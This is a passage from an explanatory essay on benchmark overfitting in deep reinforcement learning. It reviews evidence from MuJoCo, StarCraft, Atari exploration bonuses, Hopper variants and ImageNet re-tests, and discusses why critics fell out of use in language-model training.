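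The sine-wave robots did use some sensor feedback. A small controller read each joint's current angle and speed and turned the desired angles into forces. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one, but the deep RL agents had to set the forces themselves.

The higher benchmark score didn't carry over to a real robot. On a cat-sized four-legged robot, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 in reality, because its jerky commands didn't suit the motors. With sine waves, the robot's speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a policy for real hardware, so SAC could probably have done better. A robot driven by sine waves ignores its surroundings, so it can't recover from a fall.

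### Winning at StarCraft with a clock

SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark for teams of agents, had a similar weakness. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only the current time step and their own identity. The agents could not see the positions or health of allies and enemies, so they could only learn a schedule of actions. The training algorithm still had access to the full game state.

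With MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, the agents that saw only the time did as well as normal agents on several maps. On others they won often, but clearly less often than normal agents. Ellis and colleagues also trained time-only agents with QMIX on the maps that time-only MAPPO hadn't fully solved. Both methods failed on only four of the 14 maps.

A schedule can work because each SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, and the game has little randomness. Some Atari games also reward fixed sequences of actions. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict a trained QMIX team's value estimates from the time step alone. The typical error was below 12% of the average value on all but one of the maps tested.

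Their new benchmark, SMACv2, picks the units and starting positions at random in each episode. The agents that saw only the time failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO, which win nearly every battle on most SMAC maps, won only about half on SMACv2 maps with equal teams and far fewer when outnumbered. QMIX clearly beat MAPPO on two of the new maps. It also beat its more complicated successor, QPLEX, on several, as it had on the original SMAC when both used the same code-level tricks.

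### Why random search suits these robots

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, explain why random search does well on MuJoCo and where it should fail. They compared simple versions of the two approaches and calculated how many samples each needs, at most, to get close to a policy that small changes can't improve. Leaving out constants, the limits are:

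- d²/ε³ for random changes to the policy's weights, as in ARS
- p²H⁴/ε⁴ for random changes to its actions, as in policy-gradient methods

If a method explores by varying the actions, longer episodes make it harder to identify which actions affected the return. Random search avoids this problem by varying the policy's weights instead, but it has more to search when the policy is large. MuJoCo episodes can last 1,000 steps and a linear policy has few weights, so both favour random search.

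Vemula and colleagues confirmed the pattern on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, where varying the actions worked better than ARS in short episodes but worse in longer ones. They also tested the opposite case, using a network with 21,840 weights to recognize handwritten digits, with a single decision per image. A basic policy-gradient method beat ARS on this task. The formulas give only upper limits for simplified algorithms, so they can't predict whether ARS or SAC will perform better, but they suggest that random search will perform poorly when a large network has to interpret images.

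Atari mostly fits that prediction. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested random networks with over four million weights on 13 Atari games and kept the best one for each game. DQN scored higher on ten of the games, often by a wide margin, and trained on only a fifth as many frames. On Seaquest, it scored 5,861, against 503 for the best random network.

The three exceptions were Frostbite, Skiing and Venture. In Frostbite, one random network built igloos and scored a median of 3,170 points over 200 different starts, about four times DQN's average. Such et al. conclude that some games on which well-known methods score badly may be easy. A small improvement over DQN on Frostbite would therefore be weak evidence of progress.

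### What an easy benchmark can tell

When very different methods get similar scores, the benchmark separates them poorly. On Swimmer, the linear policy, ARS and the sine waves all score between 356 and 366, so a score of 370 is almost no evidence that a new method is better. The earlier model split a measured gain into a transferable part, a benchmark-specific part and luck. In that model, the transferable part has a small variance on a task like Swimmer, so most of a small lead comes from the other two parts.

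This varies by task. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored more than four times as much as the sine waves and more than twice as much as ARS, which had ten times the training, so the simple methods' results are no reason to dismiss SAC's lead there.

The results also don't show that SAC or PPO was overfit to MuJoCo. A complicated method may be unnecessary for making a simulated robot run forward but still be the best choice for harder problems. Recht thinks the results suggest that the MuJoCo tasks are much easier than people believed, and separately argues that having so few benchmarks encourages overfitting.

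Simple methods can also be fitted to a benchmark. ARS couldn't learn Humanoid until Mania and colleagues rescaled the sensor readings. But this rescaling makes ARS impractical on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, because the readings there can grow exponentially while the policy is still bad.

One of the paper's reviewers made a broader version of this objection in the reports that NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) published with the paper. The reviewer complained that Mania and colleagues had used different versions of ARS on different robots, and argued that customized algorithms usually do well on specific problems, while the strength of complex methods is their generality. The complaint about using different versions is fair, though SAC's designers had also tuned its reward scale for each robot. The claim about generality may be right too, but results from a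 handful of simulated walking robots can't establish it.

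## The same methods in altered and new environments

Replications and comparisons with simpler methods use the same benchmark, so a direct test of overfitting needs an environment that the method's designers didn't use for tuning. If the method fails there with its old settings but works after researchers retune it, its designers had fitted the settings to the benchmark. If retuning doesn't help, the idea itself may suit only the benchmark.

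### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

The Atari benchmark originally included this kind of test. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) cited Whiteson and colleagues' warning about method overfitting and used separate games for tuning and testing. They tuned their methods on Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders, then tested them on 50 other games drawn at random from 123 suitable ones listed on Wikipedia. Ideally, a designer would run the finished method on the test games once and change nothing afterwards.

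They used the split to compare five ways of preparing the input for a simple learning algorithm. The most elaborate, DISCO, finds moving objects on the screen, sorts them into classes, and tracks their positions and speeds. It has extra settings, such as the maximum number of classes and how often a class must appear to count. On the five tuning games, DISCO looked mediocre but usable, scoring 61% to 96% as much as the best of the five designs. It did far worse on the test games, scoring zero on Battle Zone, River Raid and Time Pilot, where random play scored about 2,900, 1,600 and 3,500. Across all 55 games, a design called BASS, which mainly records which colours appear in which part of the screen, did significantly better than DISCO on 48 and significantly worse on five.

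Later researchers applied the split inconsistently. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that some chose hyperparameters using the whole suite, and a few optimized them for each game separately. Castro writes that separate tuning games have become less common and that many papers use a single set of games for everything. Some researchers still kept separate tuning games. C51, for example, was tuned on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout.

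Holding out test games also becomes less effective against overfitting over time, because researchers read papers that report scores on those games and build on the methods that did well.

### Games an agent can learn by heart

Neither the Atari 2600 nor the original ALE had a source of randomness. Each game started in the same state, and the same joystick movements always had the same result, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to search for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

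Their remedy, sticky actions, gives the emulator a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, so a new action starts late a quarter of the time but fails to start at all only about once in 256 times. This hardly affects a player who watches the screen, but a memorized sequence with 20 changes of action will run exactly on time in only about 0.3% of attempts.

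Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and a linear method called Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST on the five original tuning games, with and without sticky actions. Each agent trained for 50 million frames. The table also includes random-play scores from the original ALE paper, which measured performance somewhat differently.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Random play | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
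| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 288 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 435 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 108 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 156 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute outscored DQN on two of the five games, but sticky actions reduced it to roughly the level of random play. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and almost nothing on the other games, and the linear method lost between 1% and 19%. The agents learned the altered games from scratch, so the results test the methods and not just finished agents. Because DQN lost so little, the benchmark's lack of randomness can't explain its scores.

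Earlier fixes were weaker. DQN's designers made the agent wait a random number of steps at the start of each test game, and another group started games from positions that human players had reached. In both cases the game is still fully predictable after the start, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. The initial wait has no effect in Freeway.

### Exploration methods outside Montezuma's Revenge

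One part of Atari research concentrated on a single game. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that an agent acting at random hardly ever finds any, and it became the standard test of exploration, meaning how an agent seeks out new situations. The usual approach was to add an exploration bonus to the game's own reward:

r = r_game + β · r_bonus

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that is large in unfamiliar situations, and the hyperparameter β sets its weight. Published scores on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 6,600 in 2016 to about 14,000 in 2018. Researchers normally tuned a bonus on this game and then tested it on a few other games with rare rewards.

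In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested four of these bonuses on all 60 games then available. Two, CTS and PixelCNN, estimate how many times the agent has seen a similar screen, N, and give a bonus of 1/√N. The third, ICM, gives a larger bonus when the agent poorly predicts the result of its action. The fourth, RND, trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, and gives a larger bonus when the imitation is poor, which happens mostly on unfamiliar screens.

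The researchers added each bonus to the same version of Rainbow, with the same learning settings, sticky actions and 200 million frames of training. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, trying eight settings for CTS, 25 for PixelCNN and about 50 each for ICM and RND. They then ran the chosen settings five times on every game without retuning.

The researchers compared the bonuses with two simpler approaches. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. NoisyNets, which the original Rainbow used, adds random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. They tuned neither approach.

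The table shows the final scores on Montezuma's Revenge and the six other games that exploration researchers classed as hard, with rare rewards. The last row counts the games on which each method's average was higher or lower than ε-greedy's, excluding ties and Montezuma's Revenge.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
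| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Other 59 games, higher–lower | – | 24–34 | 17–41 | 23–33 | 21–36 | 43–16 |

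On the game used for tuning, three of the exploration bonuses scored about six times as much as ε-greedy. That advantage disappeared on the six other hard games, where exploration should matter most. Neither CTS nor PixelCNN beat ε-greedy on any of them, and RND beat it on only two, by tiny margins.

Each bonus beat ε-greedy on fewer than half of the other 59 games. Chance could explain the shortfall for RND, PixelCNN and ICM. CTS was clearly worse, winning 17 games and losing 41, and two equally good methods would produce a record that lopsided well under 1% of the time. CTS scored 0 on Elevator Action, where ε-greedy scored 75,946, and ICM scored 32 on Enduro, where ε-greedy scored 2,153. There were also large gains, such as CTS's 27,028 on Seaquest, compared with 16,045 for ε-greedy. A bonus changes what the agent is trying to maximize, which can lead it away from points it would otherwise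 have found easily.

NoisyNets beat ε-greedy on 43 of the 59 games. These games were not new to the method, since Rainbow's designers had used the same noise setting when they developed their agent across the whole Atari suite. The comparison is still informative, because methods developed around one game did well mainly on that game, while NoisyNets did well on most of the suite.

The experiment also undermines the apparent progress on Montezuma's Revenge itself. RND, the newer method, scored about the same as CTS when both used the same agent and amount of training. The original RND results used 1.97 billion frames of training, compared with 100 million for CTS. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore credit much of the improvement to better underlying agents and other differences in training. In an earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning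 Environment* (2019), they acknowledge leaving out techniques from the RND paper that had been critical to its final score, so the full RND method might have kept a lead over CTS.

### Retuning the bonuses

Tuning on such an unusual game might have made the bonuses too strong for ordinary games. To check, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout, then reran them on the whole suite.

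For CTS, the best β fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001. On Seaquest, one of the new tuning games, CTS's lead over ε-greedy in average performance over training grew from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus did better on easy games outside the new tuning set, and both still did much better than ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge.

The new search gave the same β for RND as before, 0.00005, and the researchers didn't retune its learning rate, so RND ran with identical settings. Tuning β on Montezuma's Revenge therefore can't explain why RND failed to help on most games. If there was overfitting here, it was in the choice of method, because researchers across the field had kept the bonuses that worked on one game.

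Other explanations are possible. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, so it may already get much of the benefit that a bonus gave older agents. Some games may also no longer be hard to explore. Games were originally classified as hard because DQN failed on them with ε-greedy exploration, and Rainbow does well on some of them without a bonus. Pitfall! is still a fair test, because ε-greedy makes no progress on it, but no bonus produced a positive score there either. When training was extended to a billion frames, only RND continued to improve on Montezuma's Revenge, and none of the methods seemed to benefit on the other hard games.

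Later work gives mixed support. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced another counting bonus, CFN, and found that CFN, PixelCNN and RND performed about equally on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge. However, CFN beat RND when the researchers made the actions stickier.

*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports a more favourable result. Its bonus, RECODE, reached superhuman scores on all eight games in a standard hard-exploration set, with six seeds per game. So a bonus can work well in games other than Montezuma's Revenge. But researchers had been using that set since 2016, so the games weren't new, and the tests didn't use sticky actions.

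### Two versions of Hopper

The simulated one-legged robot Hopper allows an unusually close comparison, because OpenAI's Gym library and the DeepMind Control Suite each include a version of it that runs in MuJoCo. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained the same algorithms on both versions.

The tasks differ in three main ways. DeepMind's robot has an extra joint in its torso. DeepMind's reward always lies between 0 and 1 per step, while Gym rewards speed and adds a bonus for staying upright. Gym ends the episode when the robot falls, whereas DeepMind's version always runs for 1,000 steps, and a fallen robot earns nothing.

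Three of the algorithms learn from rewards. SAC is the off-policy method described earlier. MBPO also learns to predict how the robot will move and trains a SAC agent partly on these predictions. ALM learns a compressed model of the task together with its policy. The papers that introduced all three reported results from Gym. Voelcker and colleagues ran them with 30 seeds and kept the published or standard hyperparameters for both versions.

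On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On DeepMind's version, SAC did poorly but learned something, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Moderate retuning didn't fix this. When episodes in Gym's version no longer ended early, MBPO did worse, but ALM and SAC scored about as well as before, so early ending can't be the main explanation for the difference between the two versions.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns a set of skills without any reward. It trains a second network to predict which skill the robot is using, and favours skills that are easy to tell apart. On Gym's Hopper, its designers had found various hops and other movements. On DeepMind's Hopper, the robot mostly moved into a distinctive pose and stayed there. Such poses are easy to tell apart, and DeepMind's version doesn't end the episode when the robot falls, so it has no reason to stay on its foot. DIAYN's interesting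 skills therefore came partly from Gym's early-ending rule, which nobody had considered part of the algorithm.

Levine, Nair's doctoral supervisor, co-wrote the papers on all four algorithms, so this evidence concerns the kind of work Nair was describing. However, ALM appeared in 2023, after the period in question.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO on 15 challenging DeepMind tasks, using the same hyperparameters and model structure that had succeeded in Gym. MBPO failed to improve its policy on six of them, several of which have close counterparts in Gym. On some of the other tasks, it learned no faster than SAC. MBPO is SAC with added training on predicted experience, so the paper attributes the failures to that training, which had previously made MBPO look better than SAC. The experiment didn't retune MBPO for the new tasks, so it shows that the published version transfers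 badly, but not that every version would.

### Changing the rules around the game

Researchers can also change how a benchmark presents its tasks. Castro did this for Atari, running DQN with five seeds while varying conventions that most papers take for granted. The number of frames each action lasts and the number of recent frames in DQN's input both made a large difference to its scores. The original ALE experiments held each action for five frames. DQN's designers changed this to four, and later researchers mostly kept that number.

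Most code libraries follow another convention, offering the agent only the joystick inputs that have distinct effects in the current game, which leaves eight of the 18 in Phoenix. Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle that moved continuously, and the ALE reduces it to three positions. Castro found that restricting the inputs can change scores a lot, much as the life-loss setting does. A researcher who tunes a learning rate under these conventions is fitting it to the conventions as well as the games, and probably won't notice because the library sets them by default.

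*The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about variants of a task. Papers usually report results on a few selected versions, each with fixed details, even when researchers care about a whole family of similar tasks. In the paper's experiments, methods often ranked in a substantially different order over the whole family than on the selected versions. Whiteson and colleagues designed their randomly drawn task variants to avoid this problem.

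### Agents that fail on easier games

Altered environments can also be used to test trained agents, rather than the methods that trained them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games, some of them easier than the originals. They trained agents on the original games and tested them on the easier ones without further training. Human players coped with the changes, but the agents' scores dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, patterns that predict reward in the original game but have little to do with playing it well.

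Like other demonstrations of brittle agents, this is weak evidence that the methods overfit to Atari. DQN might learn the easier version well if it trained on it from the start. The same caution applies to Raffin and colleagues' four-legged robot, which nearly stopped moving under SAC. They transferred a finished policy from the simulator to the robot, but testing SAC as a method would require training it on the robot.

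Still, the two problems can be connected. If researchers always train and test agents in the same game, method changes that help agents find shortcuts will raise scores, and so will changes that help them learn how the game works. Researchers would then tend to keep both kinds of change.

### Does a new ranking mean overfitting?

The ranking of two methods can reverse in a new environment even if neither was overfitted to the old one. One may suit tasks with rare rewards, while the other may suit tasks that involve controlling many joints. Rankings also change within a benchmark, as those of DQN and Rainbow did across Castro's different selections of Atari games.

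The earlier model, which splits a gain into transferable, benchmark-specific and lucky parts, can be used to estimate roughly how much one reversal shows. Suppose there are enough seeds to remove luck, and the effects specific to each environment are independent. If the transferable part has four times the variance of the environment-specific part, a typical pair of methods will swap places in a new environment about 20% of the time. If the ratio is reversed, so that leads are mostly specific to the benchmark, they will swap about 44% of the time. A single reversal is therefore only about twice as likely when leads are mostly benchmark-specific as when they mostly transfer. Reversals in three unrelated pairs of methods would be about ten times as likely. Three reversals of the same pair, each in a different new environment, would add little to the first, because all three depend on the same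 benchmark result.

The direction of the changes is more informative. A method's relative performance should improve in some new environments and decline in others if the tasks merely differ, but it should mostly decline if the method's designers fitted it to a benchmark. All four exploration bonuses had big leads on Montezuma's Revenge, but none kept a lead across the rest of the suite. This pattern fits overfitting better than ordinary variation, though it doesn't prove that tuning was the cause, because a method can suit a game by accident.

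Whiteson and colleagues' definition also requires that the method was intended for the new environment. A bonus designed for games with rare rewards can reasonably lower the score on Pong by a few points, so results on the six other hard games are stronger evidence against the bonuses than results on the full suite, even though the sample is much smaller. This defense is weaker for MBPO, because a method that learned to hop forward in one version of MuJoCo is surely intended to work on the same task in another.

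Testing methods tuned on Gym on DeepMind's tasks, and vice versa, would help to separate overfitting from a difference in difficulty. If each group fails on the other's benchmark, then each probably fits its own. If both groups struggle on DeepMind's Hopper, that task may simply be harder. Voelcker and colleagues mention that TD-MPC2 does well on DeepMind's Hopper even though it also learns a model of the task. They didn't run it on Gym's version because its code might have needed substantial changes to handle episodes that end early.

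## Evidence against heavy overfitting

Image classification is the best precedent for a field that made real progress despite reusing its benchmarks for years. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, using fresh images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. They then ran published classifiers on both the old and new images.

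Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. None of the 15 classifiers that the paper highlights moved more than three places. The table shows six of these 15.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Old test images | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
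| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Newer image classifiers led older ones by more on new test images than on the old ones. If the lead had come from tuning on the old images, it should have shrunk on the new ones. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 percentage points on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.11 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

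The CIFAR-10 figure makes the results look slightly better than they are, because scores near 100% had little room to rise on the old test. The best classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of random features, a much older method, almost doubled. The ranking of the classifiers is the same whether measured by accuracy or error rate.

Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They used one pool of images to make three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how readily paid labellers had matched each image to its class. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the least obvious images, 3.2 points lower on the middle version and 2.1 points higher on the most obvious ones. However, they can't rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every classifier's score on it by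 a similar amount, which would leave the ranking intact.

Reusing the ImageNet test set has done little damage, perhaps partly because the classifiers resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Luck raises the scores of similar classifiers on the same images, so choosing the highest scorer selects less for luck. By the standard calculation, 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 classifiers to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, if researchers fix the list in advance. Allowing for similarity roughly quadruples that number.

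Contestants on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, see their scores on a public test set while they work, but a hidden set decides the final ranking. Schneider and colleagues cite a large 2019 study by Rebecca Roelofs and others that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public sets despite repeated submissions.

### Why images may be a poor guide to games

These results show that a benchmark can remain useful after years of competition on it. But RL differs from image classification in several ways that make overfitting more likely.

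RL benchmarks have far fewer test cases than ImageNet, which can weaken even safeguards against overfitting. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which hides small changes in score from contestants, is one explanation for ImageNet's resistance to overfitting. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

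RL scores also vary with the random seeds, and comparing similar methods doesn't cancel that variation. Two nearly identical classifiers make nearly the same mistakes, so comparing them on the same images is fairly precise. But if twenty groups each test a small variation on SAC, each group gets its own draw of seeds, however similar the methods are. Similarity should help with the other source of error, the fit to particular games, since close relatives of Rainbow probably suit the same games.

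Recht and colleagues could draw new images from the same sources as the old ones, but RL researchers have to use different tasks because nobody can draw a new Atari game from the process that produced the first 57. The closest equivalents so far are the tests on two versions of Hopper and the tests of exploration bonuses on the wider Atari suite, and the ranking changed a lot in both.

Tuning was probably more equal in image classification too. Each classifier in the ImageNet test used settings chosen by its own designers, whereas RL papers often compare a new method with a baseline tuned by the new method's designers. Kaggle contestants also have different incentives from researchers. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three contests, notes that researchers writing papers put their skill into tuning their own methods, while contestants use whatever they think will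 win.

### Methods that worked elsewhere

Better evidence from RL itself comes from methods that people adopted for other purposes, most clearly PPO. OpenAI made PPO its default RL algorithm, according to *Lessons from John Schulman*, a set of notes on one of its creators, and later used it to train language models on human feedback. In that procedure, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and RL trains the model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. In the InstructGPT study, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO accounts for only part of this result, since the training also used example answers written by people.

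PPO also works for training language models, a task that has little in common with making HalfCheetah run, so it can't be just a collection of tricks for MuJoCo. On MuJoCo, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of PPO's lead over TRPO to code details rather than clipping, but clipping did well with language models. According to a one-line summary on Backlist, Schulman has said that the probability ratios and clipping became useful there for reasons the original paper didn't anticipate, including numerical errors and training on slightly outdated data. A benchmark can therefore also understate an idea's value.

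Off-policy methods have also had successes. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues used a descendant of DQN to steer Loon's internet balloons through the stratosphere. In 2022, Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony used a variant of SAC to train an agent that beat top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Both methods predict a range of possible rewards, as C51 had done on Atari. In a more ordinary example, *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) used TD3, a successor to DDPG, to train a building's ventilation controller.

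These successes show that some methods were useful beyond the benchmarks, but not how much of a typical published gain was real. Engineers adapted each method to its new job, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. PPO, SAC and DQN are also among the few algorithms, out of hundreds, that stayed in use. Lu, Kuba and colleagues, in an award entry for their work on automatically discovered RL algorithms, point out that developers trained the newest language models at the time with PPO, which was already six years old. Researchers had spent those six years publishing methods that beat PPO on benchmarks, but none had replaced it for this purpose.

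### One setting for many domains

A method that needs retuning for every task may be fitted to its benchmark, so researchers have tried to build methods that work on very different tasks without retuning. The Dreamer series is a good example because its earlier versions did need retuning. Dreamer learns a model of its environment and trains an actor and a critic on experience simulated by that model. For a new task, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, recommended trying four values of one hyperparameter, four of another and two of the discount factor, which makes 32 combinations.

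In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, without tuning its hyperparameters for each one. The tasks differed in whether the agent saw images or joint positions, and in whether it chose from a list of actions or set continuous forces. DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods overall and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples.

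Most of the changes that made this possible keep numbers in a manageable range. For instance, DreamerV3 compresses large inputs with a logarithm-like function and rescales returns by their percentiles. Its other components were already in use during the disputed period. Like DQN, it replays stored experience, up to five million steps, and it also relies on a value function.

DreamerV3 counts against Nair's view that the ideas that work have fewer hyperparameters. It has more than any other algorithm that Adkins and colleagues counted, yet one set of values works on all 150 tasks. The tasks weren't held out, since its designers could see results from these benchmarks while they chose the values. Still, 150 varied tasks constrain a single configuration much more than 57 Atari games constrained Rainbow's.

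*Flying on Imagination* (2026) provides some evidence from new tasks. It applied a DreamerV3-style model to drone navigation, varied four important hyperparameters, and found that the same configuration could work in all its flight environments. But this part of the study measured how well the model predicted what the drone would see, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that the drone will fly well.

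Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar goal with a simpler method, MR.Q. Like Dreamer and similar methods, MR.Q trains the network's internal representation by predicting what happens next, but unlike Dreamer, it never plans or trains on imagined experience. It learns a value function from replayed data, so it belongs to the off-policy family that Nair found disappointing.

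With one set of hyperparameters, MR.Q was competitive with both specialized and general methods on 118 environments from four benchmarks, which covered Atari, Gym's MuJoCo robots and the DeepMind Control Suite with and without images. It used fewer network parameters and trained much faster than the general model-based methods. Handling both Gym and DeepMind tasks unchanged is real progress, because MBPO and ALM had succeeded on Gym's Hopper but failed on DeepMind's. But researchers had been using these benchmarks for years, so the result is better evidence of breadth than of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

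### A learning rule fitted to Atari

The most direct test of whether fitting to Atari is harmful comes from DeepMind's *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), in which a computer searched for the learning rule itself. The rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's recent experience and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. Many agents learn to play Atari with this rule, and the system keeps adjusting it to raise their scores, which tunes it to Atari more thoroughly than any human researcher could.

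The rule, Disco57, reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, where 1 is the human level, and beat the best human-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also transferred to three benchmarks that played no part in the search: Procgen's randomly generated games, the survival game Crafter, and the complicated dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, came from a search over a wider set of environments and did better still.

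A method fitted to 57 varied Atari games can therefore generalize beyond them. This is evidence against the strongest overfitting claim, that selecting methods on Atari mostly rewards quirks of Atari. Yet Disco103's improvement suggests that a more diverse set of environments than Atari alone helps further. Methods found by an automated search with enormous computing power, scored on all 57 games, may also generalize better than those chosen by a researcher who compares a few variants with three seeds each.

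An earlier version of this research, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to value functions. The 2025 agents still learn an action-value function, but they also make predictions whose meaning the search determines. Some of these turned out to anticipate large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be.

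### Why language-model training dropped the critic

Nair cited value functions and off-policy learning as exciting ideas that had not worked out. Value functions had lost popularity by then. According to a summary on daily.dev, Schulman discussed why they are "currently unpopular" in RL in a December 2025 interview. But people can abandon a method for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

Early language-model training did use value functions. PPO needs a critic, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer, and developers usually made it from a copy of the language model. Many then switched to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the rewards. The advantage of answer i is

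A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_r

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r its standard deviation. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, including correct early steps in a solution that later goes wrong.

GRPO is closer to earlier RL than it looks. It keeps PPO's clipping, and its group average estimates how well the model will do on a prompt, which is the prompt's value. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes a close variant of this average as a value function that needs no training. GRPO can use this average because a computer can restart the same prompt any number of times, whereas a robot in the real world usually can't return to exactly the same state repeatedly.

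A critic also essentially doubles the memory needed for training, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. In the MuJoCo papers, the critic was a small network that needed very little memory by comparison.

Critics can also be inaccurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed language model would solve a maths problem from a partial solution, using ten seeds for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. Shan and colleagues argue that judging a partial solution can take many steps of reasoning, while an ordinary critic must give its estimate in one pass through the network. When they let the critic write out its reasoning first, its estimates improved,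 and so did the model it helped to train.

Finally, the tasks were different. Stanford CS224R, a course on deep RL, describes RL for language models as "fairly short-horizon or very online", meaning it involves short tasks or a constant supply of fresh data. Value functions and off-policy learning matter most when tasks are long and data is scarce.

### When a critic helps

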